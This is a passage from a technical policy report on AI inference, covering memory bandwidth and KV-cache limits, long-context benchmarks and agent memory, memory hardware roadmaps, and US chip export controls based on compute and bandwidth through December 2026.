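| H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 4.6 ms | 17.0 ms | 27% |

The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but was only 3.7 times as fast. The A100 was barely faster than the L40S, even though it has more than twice the bandwidth.

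Chen attributes the gap mainly to the computer's central processor, which has to start about 280 small programs on the chip for every token. Each program runs long enough on an L4 to hide the delay before the next one, but an H100 finishes quickly and then sits idle. To test this, Chen used CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records the whole sequence and replays it with a single command. In ten sessions on the H100, CUDA Graphs cut the average time per token from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds. On the L4 the improvement was only about 3%, as Chen had predicted.

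The experiment confirms that this delay exists, but not that it explains most of the gap. The H100 took about 10 milliseconds longer than its minimum time in those sessions, and CUDA Graphs removed only three of those milliseconds. Even with CUDA Graphs on, the chip reached 39% of the speed its bandwidth allows. Chen nevertheless calls the delay the binding constraint on the H100.

Commercial services probably come closer to the limit. Chen ran the models in PyTorch, a general-purpose AI library, whereas specialised serving software already uses CUDA Graphs. The delay should also matter less for larger models. Llama 3 70B has two and a half times as many layers as the 8-billion-parameter version, so it has to start roughly two and a half times as many programs, but it has to read almost nine times as many parameters.

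Software made a large difference on the L4 too. Storing Qwen-2.5-7B in about 4 bits per parameter should have cut the reading time to roughly a quarter of the 16-bit figure. One common software package took 59.4 milliseconds, barely less than the 16-bit time of 62.3. Another took 45.2 milliseconds, and a third, which its developers had tuned for this type of chip, took 17.4. An outsider who knew only the model's size and the chip's bandwidth could not have predicted which of these speeds to expect.

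Batching came closer to the theory's prediction. On the H100 with CUDA Graphs, a pass for four requests took 25% longer than a pass for one, so total output per second was 3.2 times as high. The roofline formula's upper limit was almost four times.

### Measured speed with many users

In *Mind the Memory Gap*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025) measured activity across an H100 and found that most of its arithmetic capacity was idle even when a model with 2.7 billion parameters served 256 requests at once. Raising the batch size from 1 to 256 increased output only 34-fold, from 225 to 7,607 tokens a second. This contradicts what engineers have often assumed, that very large batches make decode compute-bound.

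The bottleneck was attention. All users share the parameters, but each has a separate KV cache. A larger batch therefore increases the data that attention must read as fast as it increases the arithmetic, so attention's arithmetic intensity doesn't rise. At the largest batches, the chip spent more than half of its attention cycles waiting for data.

The same group repeated the measurements with newer models. For Mistral-7B, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2026), in *SLIM*, measured an attention intensity of about 4 FLOP per byte at every batch size from 4 to 258. This follows from the model's design. Attention consists of parallel units called heads, and in Mistral-7B four heads share each cached key and value. Each cached number takes up two bytes and needs one multiplication and one addition per head, which makes eight operations for two bytes, or four per byte.

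At a batch size of 258, attention used 92% of the available memory bandwidth. The units that perform most of the model's arithmetic were active less than 30% of the time on average during decode. Once the batch size exceeded 64, attention took longer than the large matrix multiplications that use most of the parameters.

These experiments probably make memory look somewhat more limiting than it is for the largest services. The H100s were an unusual version with a bandwidth of 1.62 TB/s, about half the standard figure, which raises the ridge point to around 610. The models were also small, which tends to mean large caches relative to their parameters.

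Large services handle far more requests at once. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a system that decodes 17,280 requests together, 60 on each of 288 processor dies. Each chip contains two dies and generates 2,400 tokens a second, while each user receives 20. DeepSeek's H800s each average 1,850 tokens a second in decode and 4,026 in prefill, excluding input text whose KV cache is already stored.

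DeepSeek generates many tokens per second during decoding but uses little of the H800's arithmetic capacity. Its V3 and R1 models use about 37 billion of their 671 billion parameters for each token, so generating 1,850 tokens a second takes about 137 trillion FLOP/s. This is 7% of the H800's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, though attention adds some arithmetic.

Low utilisation of this kind is normal for a mixture-of-experts model. Liu analyses a similar DeepSeek model in which each token uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer. Different tokens use different experts, so for a batch of 64 tokens the chips must read about 87% of the experts, and each of those processes only two or three tokens. Liu calculates an intensity of about 11 FLOP per byte for this batch, whereas a dense model in the same 8-bit format would reach 128 if its caches took no time to read. At 11 FLOP per byte, an H20 that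 used 80% of its bandwidth would use only 12% of its arithmetic speed. Liu had not yet tested these calculations against a running system.

The network between chips can also be the bottleneck. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) considers a system in which each chip holds one expert and processes about 32 tokens at a time. Sending data between the chips would take at least 14.76 milliseconds per output token, which limits each user to about 67 tokens a second, even with faster memory or arithmetic.

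### When "inference is memory-bound" is true

Memory bandwidth limits decode when a model serves one user or a few. This includes almost everyone who runs a model on a personal device, since they have no other users to share a batch with. Bi and colleagues calculated ridge points between 9 and 38 FLOP per byte for five such devices, ranging from a Raspberry Pi to a gaming graphics card. All are far above the intensity of about 1 for a 16-bit model. But Chen's measurements show that even here, doubling the bandwidth does not necessarily double the speed.

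With large batches, the arithmetic on the parameters can become compute-bound while attention remains memory-bound in the same pass, and network communication may be slower than either. Patel and Singh describe attention during decode as limited by bandwidth at any batch size. That fits Mistral-7B, but attention is compute-bound with DeepSeek's compressed cache on a single H20-3e.

Memory bandwidth does not limit prefill unless the prompt is short. It also does not limit a dense model on H20-3e chips once the batch exceeds about 31, as long as the conversations are short. Prefill can take up most of a system's time. Suppose Llama 3 70B runs on two H100s and summarises documents of 10,000 tokens in 100 tokens each, six at a time, which is about as many as fit in memory. Each document needs at least 0.7 seconds of compute-bound prefill, but its share of the memory-bound decode is only about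 0.4 seconds.

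## How longer contexts use up memory

A model's context is all the text it can take into account at once, including the user's prompt, any documents, and what the model has written so far. The context takes up more memory with every token. The amount depends on the design of the model's attention layers, and training compute does not determine it.

### The size of the KV cache

For each token, every layer stores keys and values in one or more key-value heads. Each key or value is a list of numbers whose length is the head dimension, so the size of the cache in bytes is:

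*2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens*

The 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. Llama 3 70B, the example model of the previous section, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. With 16-bit (two-byte) numbers, every token adds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. The model's parameters take up 140 GB, and the cache for one conversation compares with them as follows:

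| Tokens in the context | KV cache | Compared with the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.3 GB | 1% |
| 131,072 | 43 GB | 31% |
| 427,000 | 140 GB | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 328 GB | 234% |

Two H100s have 20 GB left for caches, which is enough for one conversation of about 61,000 tokens. A conversation of a million tokens would need at least six H100s. The longest contexts are hypothetical for this model, but several current models accept a million tokens.

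Long contexts also slow the model down because it rereads the cache for each new token. At 131,072 tokens, the chips read 183 GB per token instead of 140 GB, which takes 31% longer. At a million tokens, the reading takes 3.3 times as long.

In practice, the slowdown can be larger than the extra data alone would explain. When Chen lengthened the context of Mistral-7B from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens on an L4 chip, the amount of data to read rose by only 13%, but Chen's figures imply the time per token more than doubled, from about 67 to 157 milliseconds. The general-purpose software in that study probably handled the longer cache inefficiently.

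Of the EU's criteria, the number of parameters comes closest to measuring memory, but it is a poor guide to the size of the cache. Qwen-2.5-7B has slightly more parameters than Mistral-7B, but its cache takes up 57 KB per token, compared with 131 KB for Mistral, because Qwen has half as many key-value heads and four fewer layers.

Batching does not reduce this burden, because each conversation has its own cache. If sixteen people use Llama 3 70B with contexts of 131,072 tokens each, their caches take up 687 GB in total. Eight attention heads share each cached key and value in this model, compared with four in Mistral-7B. Attention therefore performs about 8 FLOP per byte instead of 4, whatever the batch size, which is still far below the ridge points of the H800 and the H20-3e.

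Caches also take up storage between requests. DeepSeek keeps them on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours, according to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). If a user returns to a conversation within that time, the system can reload the cache instead of repeating most of the prefill.

### Designs that store or read less

Early language models such as GPT-3, from 2020, gave every attention head its own keys and values. Patel and Singh calculate that GPT-3 would need 618 GB of cache for 131,072 tokens. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3 70B has 64 heads but only 8 sets, so its cache is an eighth of the size it would be with one set per head. Patel and Singh report that grouped-query attention keeps most of the quality of the original design, and the Llama, Mistral and Gemma model families all use it.

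Latent attention compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one shorter list of numbers. In DeepSeek-V3.1, this list takes up 1,152 bytes per token in each layer, compared with 4,096 bytes for the keys and values in Llama 3 70B. Patel and Singh say that models using latent attention match or exceed the quality of models with separate keys and values for every head.

Switching an existing model to latent attention is harder than training a model with it from the start. Meng and Pan converted Llama-3-8B to a variant that can run with 28% of the original cache, but its average score on eight tests fell from 69.0% to 56.9%. Further training on about 30 billion tokens restored the average, though the model still scored lower than the original on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge (57.6% compared with 62.1%). By the parameter-based formula, the further training took about 1.4 × 10^21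 FLOP, or 0.2% of the compute used to train the original model. A developer can therefore greatly reduce a model's memory needs while hardly changing its training-compute total.

Sparse attention reads only part of the cache for each new token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that combines it with compression. Some layers merge every four tokens into one cache entry, and a small scoring component then selects the entries that seem most relevant to the new token. Other layers merge every 128 tokens and read all the resulting entries. Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since these usually matter most. At a million tokens, the larger version, V4-Pro, has a cache a tenth the size of its predecessor's and about 2% of the size it would be with 16-bit grouped-query attention like Llama 3 70B's.

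The compression reduces how much memory the cache needs. Selecting entries reduces only reading and arithmetic, because the system must still store the entries it skips in case a later token needs them. *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU–GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) calculates that a DeepSeek-V4 model's cache for 32 requests of about 64,000 tokens each takes 14.6 GB, of which 14.1 GB belongs to the layers that read selectively. Llama 3 70B would need 687 GB for the same requests.

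Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a summary of fixed size, which the model updates at every token. The model can't recover details that the summary has lost, so developers usually combine linear layers with some ordinary attention layers. If three quarters of Llama 3 70B's layers used linear attention, its cache for a million tokens would shrink from 328 GB to 82 GB, plus the small fixed summaries.

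Quantisation stores each cached number in fewer bits. DeepSeek-V4 keeps most of its cache at 8 bits. V4.1-Flash uses 4 bits except for the most recent tokens, whose cache stayed at 8 bits because it was more sensitive to rounding. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with the 4-bit cache so that the model could adapt to it, and reports only a marginal loss of quality.

V4.1-Flash also shares its cache between layers. Only four of its 40 layers create a long-range cache, and most of the others reuse it. In 4-bit form, one cache entry and the key used to find it take up 356 bytes. Three of the four layers store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for every token, so each token adds 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes.

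| Model | How it saves memory | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | It does not | 4.7 MB | 4,700 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | Grouped-query attention | 0.33 MB | 328 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Compression, mostly 8-bit numbers | 3.6 KB | 3.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Compression, sharing between layers, 4-bit numbers | 0.9 KB | 0.9 GB |

The figures for GPT-3 and Llama 3 70B only show how their designs would scale, and the DeepSeek figures leave out the small cache for recent tokens.

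It is hard to tell how much quality DeepSeek gave up for these savings. On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long texts, the base version of V4.1-Flash scored 45.2, slightly above V4-Flash's 44.7, while using a quarter of the cache. But V4.1-Flash also has nearly twice as many parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. These differences could have hidden a loss in quality. V4-Pro, a much larger model, scored 51.5.

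A conversation of a million tokens takes up about 370 times as much memory with Llama 3 70B's design as with V4.1-Flash's, so a regulator who knew only how much memory a system had could not work out how long a context it supports. Even at 4 bits each, V4.1-Flash's 552 billion main parameters would take up 276 GB, as much as the caches of about 300 million-token conversations. Longer contexts also add little arithmetic. Going from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the number of operations per output token by only a quarter.

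### Advertised and usable context length

The context length a developer advertises is the most text the model accepts. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) calls it "an input limit" and points out that finding a fact, combining several facts and reasoning about them can each fail at a different length.

In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. The tasks included finding items hidden in a long text, answering questions from many documents and understanding computer code. Each model's overall score combines its results at all the lengths, with more weight on the longer ones. Extending the range from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered scores by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, while GLM-4.7 with reasoning turned off lost 60.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first up to 128,000 tokens, but Claude Opus 4.6 overtook it over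 the full range.

Part of the average decline came from truncated inputs rather than poor use of the context. When an input was too long for a model, Huang and colleagues cut out the middle, which removed some of the information the model needed.

This can't explain the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which accepts a million tokens. Its score for finding hidden items fell from 85.0 to 49.7 when the range was extended, but it still scored 98.3 at learning a task from examples in the prompt. Someone who tested only learning from examples would conclude that the model handles a million tokens almost perfectly.

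Scores also depend on how strict the test is. Huang and colleagues used only the hardest version of the hidden-item test, with eight hidden items, and required an exact match. DeepSeek used the same family of tests at a million tokens, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.3, V4-Pro 83.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 92.9. All three did worse on CorpusQA, which DeepSeek considers closer to real use. Gemini scored 53.8, V4-Pro 62.0 and Claude 71.7.

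DeepSeek found that V4-Pro's ability to find hidden items was stable up to 128,000 tokens and then declined. At a million tokens, reasoning before answering raised its score from 44.7 to more than 83.

A model can fail at harder tasks even when the input is well within its advertised context length. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well with inputs of 128,000 tokens, but their scores fell sharply when the tasks became more difficult. The length a model can handle therefore depends on the task. A law that treated context length as a sign of capability would have to specify a task and a passing score, which would amount to measuring performance directly.

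The models in these tests date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less at long lengths.

### What longer contexts add for agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Its context fills up with its actions and their results. A longer context lets it keep more of this history, but the agent can also save notes and files outside the context, so the practical value of a longer context depends on how much it adds to them.

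ByteDance tested this in *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of tasks that take human experts 57 hours on average. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 42 of the tasks for 12 hours each, once with a context of 200,000 tokens and once with a million. It could save files and notes in both cases. With the longer context, it scored 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve.

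This is good evidence that context length can change what a model achieves while its training compute stays the same. The effect is large enough to complicate comparisons between models. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 2.9 points on the full set of 134 tasks, but Opus ran mainly with a million-token context and GPT-5.5 with 256,000 tokens. The longer context may account for some or all of Opus's lead.

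In another *EdgeBench* experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 when it worked on a task continuously for 12 hours, and 36.1 when it made six separate two-hour attempts and kept only the best result. The agent benefited from its earlier work, but the continuous run preserved both its files and its context, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

DeepSeek also reports that extending the context to a million tokens during reinforcement learning improved V4.1-Flash's results on very long tasks. The model was still learning at the time, so the effect of context length is harder to isolate.

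A long enough task will fill any context. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes two ways for an agent to continue when this happens. In compaction, the agent starts again with only its saved notes. In context folding, it also keeps the steps it has taken since the latest note.

Good notes can greatly improve an agent's performance on long tasks. *Beyond Memory* (2026) tested agents on tasks whose descriptions ranged from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, and success generally fell as the descriptions got longer. One method, which requires better software rather than more memory, had the agent keep a summary of the current situation and its remaining work. Its success rate stayed roughly level from 96,000 to 256,000 tokens. At the longest length, it beat the best alternative by 11 to 16 points with each of three underlying models. That is more than Claude Opus 4.8 gained from a context five times as long, although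 the tasks were different.

Keeping more history can even do harm. In *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), a separate program learned how much history to keep for each of four agents that searched for information. It kept about 1,900 tokens on average for a DeepSeek model and 7,000 for a GLM model, and generally kept more for stronger agents. The paper's explanation is that the original record preserves useful detail but worsens an agent's reasoning beyond a certain length. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that the value of managing context depends on the context's size and the model's strength. It adds that developers typically test such methods on only one model.

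Some demanding tasks need little accumulated history. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, DeepSeek limited V4-Pro to 512,000 tokens and discarded the agent's earlier history instead of summarising it. V4-Pro still scored 83.4%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 at 83.7% and GPT-5.4 at 82.7%. A developer with limited memory could probably run a strong web-research agent this way, but the same approach might lose several points on day-long projects like those in *EdgeBench*.

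## Hardware roadmaps and chip rules that measure memory

Chip makers have put more and faster memory into nearly every generation of AI chip. The US government at first restricted exports of these chips according to their arithmetic speed, but now also considers memory for some of them. Its experience gives some idea of how well memory-based rules work.

### Arithmetic and bandwidth since 2020

The table compares chips by peak speed with 16-bit numbers and excludes the higher speeds that makers quote for calculations that skip zeros. *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the data-centre company Introl, gives the figures for the H200 and MI325X. The other figures are published specifications.

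| Chip | Status | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory | Bandwidth | Ridge point (FLOP per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | Released 2020 | 312 | 80 GB | 2.04 TB/s | 153 |
| Nvidia H100 | Released 2022 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 295 |
| Nvidia H200 | Released 2024 | 989 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 206 |
| AMD MI325X | Released 2024 | 1,300 | 256 GB | 6.0 TB/s | 217 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | Released 2024–25 | 2,250 | 180 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 281 |
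| AMD MI355X | Released 2025 | 2,500 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 313 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Released 2025 | 752 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 235 |
| Google Ironwood | Released 2025 | 2,307 | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | 313 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Announced for late 2026 | 4,000 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 182 |

The ridge point nearly doubled between the A100 and the H100, because arithmetic speed tripled while bandwidth grew by only 64%. Nvidia's later chips have not exceeded the H100's ridge point. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but better memory, and Rubin would increase bandwidth more than arithmetic speed.

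*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes a steeper trend than this one. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while bandwidth rose only 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep widening. But language models rarely use 64-bit numbers. From the A100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed rises about 13-fold and bandwidth about 11-fold, which leaves the gap only slightly wider than in 2020.

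The gap is still widening for smaller number formats, where makers now add most of their arithmetic speed. Nvidia gives peak 4-bit speeds of 9,000 trillion FLOP/s for the B200 and 50,000 trillion for Rubin. Since 4-bit parameters take up a quarter of the space of 16-bit ones, a dense model reaches the ridge point at a quarter of the batch size it would otherwise need. Ignoring the KV cache, that batch size is 281 requests on the B200 and 568 on Rubin. An operator using 4-bit numbers would therefore have to serve about twice as many users together to keep Rubin's arithmetic units busy as on the B200.

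Memory capacity has grown more slowly than speed or bandwidth, from 80 GB on the A100 to 288 GB on Rubin. Even so, a single Rubin chip could hold Llama 3 70B in 16-bit form and a conversation of about 450,000 tokens, while two H100s could hold the same model and a conversation of only about 61,000 tokens.

Other makers plan to add memory. AMD has announced the MI455X with 432 GB of memory and 19.6 TB/s of bandwidth. Huawei's 2025 roadmap scheduled the Ascend 950DT for the end of 2026, with 144 GB and 4 TB/s, less bandwidth than Nvidia's H200 had two years earlier.

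### Faster but scarcer memory

Most of the extra bandwidth comes from newer generations of HBM. Ma and Patterson list the first generation, from 2013, at 128 GB/s per stack and HBM4, from 2026, at 2,048 GB/s. HBM4 has twice as many connections to the processor as earlier generations. At 2,048 GB/s per stack, Rubin's eight stacks would supply 16.4 TB/s, so Nvidia's announced 22 TB/s requires stacks that run about a third faster. Nvidia plans to follow Rubin in 2027 with Rubin Ultra, which will use a faster version of HBM4 called HBM4E.

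Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM also rose by 35% from 2023 to 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, because taller stacks of denser chips are harder to make. Ordinary DDR4 computer memory roughly halved in price by both measures between 2022 and 2025. Unexpected demand then raised the prices of all kinds of memory in 2026, though Ma and Patterson expect the two trends to keep diverging in the long run.

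HBM is also in short supply. Patel and Singh cite the International Energy Agency, which expects a shortage that began in 2025 to last until at least the end of 2027. New factories can ease a shortage, but the underlying technology is also improving more slowly. The capacity of a single memory chip used to quadruple every three to six years, but the latest fourfold increase will take more than ten.

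### Designs that need less HBM

Prefill mostly needs arithmetic and decode mostly needs bandwidth, so a maker could build a different chip for each. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026) argues that the whole industry missed this opportunity for years. It cites research in which systems with different hardware for the two phases handled 1.8 to 2.5 times as much work. Sankaralingam, who works at Nvidia, uses the example to argue that AI should take over much of chip design, but the H100's high ridge point supports the criticism of the industry.

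Makers have since announced such chips. Huawei's roadmap includes two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same arithmetic speed. The 950PR, for prefill, has cheaper memory with 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, while the 950DT, for decode and training, has 4 TB/s. In September 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a prefill chip with 128 GB of graphics memory instead of HBM, for release at the end of 2026. Companies can already get part of the benefit by running prefill and decode on separate groups of identical chips, as DeepSeek does.

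Another approach is to keep the parameters in static random-access memory (SRAM), which is on the same chip as the arithmetic units. SRAM is much faster than HBM but takes up far more space per byte. Groq's first chip has about 80 TB/s of internal bandwidth but only 230 MB of SRAM, so Llama 3 70B would need more than 600 of them for its 16-bit parameters alone. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer. Each one holds 44 GB of SRAM, so the same model would need four. Ma and Patterson consider SRAM alone insufficient and note that both companies later had to add external memory. Nvidia still licensed Groq's technology in December 2025.

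Makers could also put processors in the base chip under each HBM stack, which would shorten the distance data has to travel. Ma and Patterson estimate that this would leave bandwidth unchanged but cut power use by a half to two-thirds. Custom stacks with denser connections could also increase bandwidth. Because heat escapes less easily from a stack than from a flat chip, Ma and Patterson suggest running the arithmetic slowly, which would do little harm during decode. The resulting chip would have very high bandwidth despite its low arithmetic speed.

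High-bandwidth flash (HBF) would stack flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives, in the same way as HBM. SanDisk proposed it, and SK Hynix, which supplies HBM to Nvidia, later joined the work. Ma and Patterson compare one stack of each:

| | HBF | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s |
| Power | Under 80 watts | 40 watts |
| Delay before data arrives | Thousands of nanoseconds | 10–100 nanoseconds |
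| Smallest read | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Tolerates frequent writing | No | Yes |

Inference never changes the parameters, so flash can store them. Flash could also hold reference material that rarely changes, such as a large code library. But the KV cache grows with every token, and those writes would wear out the flash, so an HBF system would still need some HBM.

HBF would help more with storing a large model than with running it quickly. In 8-bit form, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 GB, which would fit in two HBF stacks instead of 14 HBM4 stacks. But the two HBF stacks would have only a seventh of the total bandwidth. If a large batch used all the experts, reading the parameters once would take 205 milliseconds instead of 29, limiting each user to about five tokens a second.

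In 2025, SanDisk planned to deliver the first samples of high bandwidth flash (HBF) in the second half of 2026 and expected the first inference devices using it in early 2027. Researchers are still studying how best to use HBF, including in *FLINT* (2026) and *Characterizing High Bandwidth Flash for LLM Serving* (2026).

### Arithmetic limits and the H20

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The limits are based on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it uses numbers with fewer bits.

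The first version of the rule covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that could also exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but nearly the same arithmetic performance. In October 2023 the government dropped the connection-speed condition, which brought both chips under control. It also added a second tier that started at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with high arithmetic performance relative to their area.

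Nvidia then designed the H20, whose peak speed of 148 trillion FLOP/s gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the limit of 2,400. The rule did not limit memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 96 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 4 TB/s, 19% higher than the H100's. By the roofline formula, two H20s could generate up to 57 tokens a second for one user of Llama 3 70B, compared with 48 for two H100s.

China could therefore buy a chip that was poor for training and prefill but good for decode. The later H20-3e has more memory, and Meng and Pan served a modified DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters on just eight H20-3e chips.

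### Controls on memory

The first US export limit on memory bandwidth applied to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, published it in the Federal Register (2024) on 5 December 2024. It covers HBM with bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, which at the time included every HBM stack in production. The agency divided by area because a limit on total bandwidth would have let chip makers use more, smaller stacks instead.

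For example, a stack with an area of 110 square millimetres would exceed the limit at 220 GB/s, and even HBM2, introduced in 2016, supplies 307 GB/s. A licence exception lets American and allied companies send HBM below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre to packaging plants in China under certain conditions. For a stack of this size, the exception's cutoff is 363 GB/s, so HBM2 would qualify but HBM2E, at 461 GB/s, would not.

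The control was meant to slow China's production of its own AI chips, which depended on imported HBM. It does not apply to HBM already in a finished processor, and the agency continued to judge finished chips by their arithmetic performance. Chinese companies could therefore still buy the H20, even though they could not buy its memory separately.

That changed on 9 April 2025, when the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to a regulatory filing by Nvidia, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, connection speed or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the restriction extended to AMD's MI308.

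Nvidia (2025) reported an actual charge of $4.5 billion for unsold H20s and purchase commitments, in a quarter when it sold $4.6 billion worth of the chips. By late July 2025, the government had signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all, as part of a trade truce with China, according to Fortune (2025).

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China, and AMD could sell the MI325X, in return for a 25% fee to the US government. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule of 15 January 2026 put this policy into effect.

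The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets separate limits for arithmetic and memory. Officials review applications to export a chip to China case by case if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. If the chip reaches either limit, they will normally refuse. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) includes HBM and most other main memory.

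| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No, it exceeds both |
| Hypothetical chip with the H200's arithmetic and the B200's memory | 15,832 | 8,000 GB/s | No, because of bandwidth |

The arithmetic limit alone would sort the real chips in this table the same way as both limits together. In practice, the bandwidth limit stops a chipmaker from repeating the H20 strategy at a higher level by giving an H200 much faster memory. Exporters must also report a chip's memory capacity, but the rule does not limit it.

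Another condition may be a bigger obstacle to special chips for China. For any chip model, the total TPP that a company exports to China cannot exceed half the total it has shipped to American customers. Taken literally, this excludes a chip made only for the Chinese market, as the H20 was, because the company would have shipped none to American customers.

The definition of memory bandwidth also has a gap, because it counts only data moving between the processor and DRAM. It would exclude the 80 TB/s inside a Groq chip, which comes from SRAM, and the bandwidth of high-bandwidth flash. If inference hardware moves away from HBM, the agency would have to rewrite the definition.

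An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment to confirm the figures in the application. The buyer must screen its customers to keep military and other prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely.

### What is in force in December 2026

The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, again measures only arithmetic. It concerns data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will be used in a data centre, or a linked group of them, that provides such companies with more than 12 million TPP in total.

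Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100s or 758 H200s, because the two chips have the same arithmetic speed. The H200s would have 43% more total bandwidth and 76% more memory, so a Chinese company that wanted to run models for many users could get much more capacity within the limit by renting them instead of H100s. The limit is fairly strict for training, because 758 of either chip at 40% utilisation would need almost 13 months to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

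Officials chose this measure despite concerns about inference as well as training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to computing power that companies could use to train or run advanced models. It exempts recommendation systems like those that online shops and social media companies use. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient is a company headquartered in the United States.

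| Start | Control | Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Finished chips | TPP, and TPP per unit of area | In force, with later changes |
| December 2024 | HBM sold separately | Bandwidth per square millimetre | In force |
| April 2025 | The H20 and similar chips | Memory bandwidth, connection speed or both | Eased from July 2025 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200-class chips | TPP and total DRAM bandwidth | In force |
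| November 2026 | Chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | Total TPP | In force |

Few chips have reached China under the January rule. In July 2026 a US official told Congress that only a very small quantity of H200s had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China requires its own import licences and that the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. James adds that most of the chips the United States had licensed for each company, thought to be up to 100,000, had to stay outside mainland China.

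In November, Nvidia stopped shipping US-approved chips to China. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026) notes that the company's chief executive did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Congress may tighten the law further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leaders in both chambers have agreed to add three export bills to the annual defence bill. One would bar sales of chips as powerful as Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. None of the bills had become law by 4 December.

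### Why a chip rule does not transfer to models

The H20 shows that companies design products to fit whatever a rule measures. Nvidia reduced the H800's connection speed when the limit depended on it, and later reduced the H20's arithmetic speed while keeping its memory fast. The government didn't require a licence for the H20 until about a year and a half after the October 2023 rule. Adding memory bandwidth to the criteria made sense for chips, because two chips with the same TPP can run a model at very different speeds.

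The agency's official reason for these controls in 2024 was to hold back Chinese chip manufacturing, and the government's stated concern in 2025 was supercomputers. Neither has much to do with the idea that a model becomes more dangerous when it runs on better memory, so the controls are weak evidence that American officials see memory as a measure of a model's risk.

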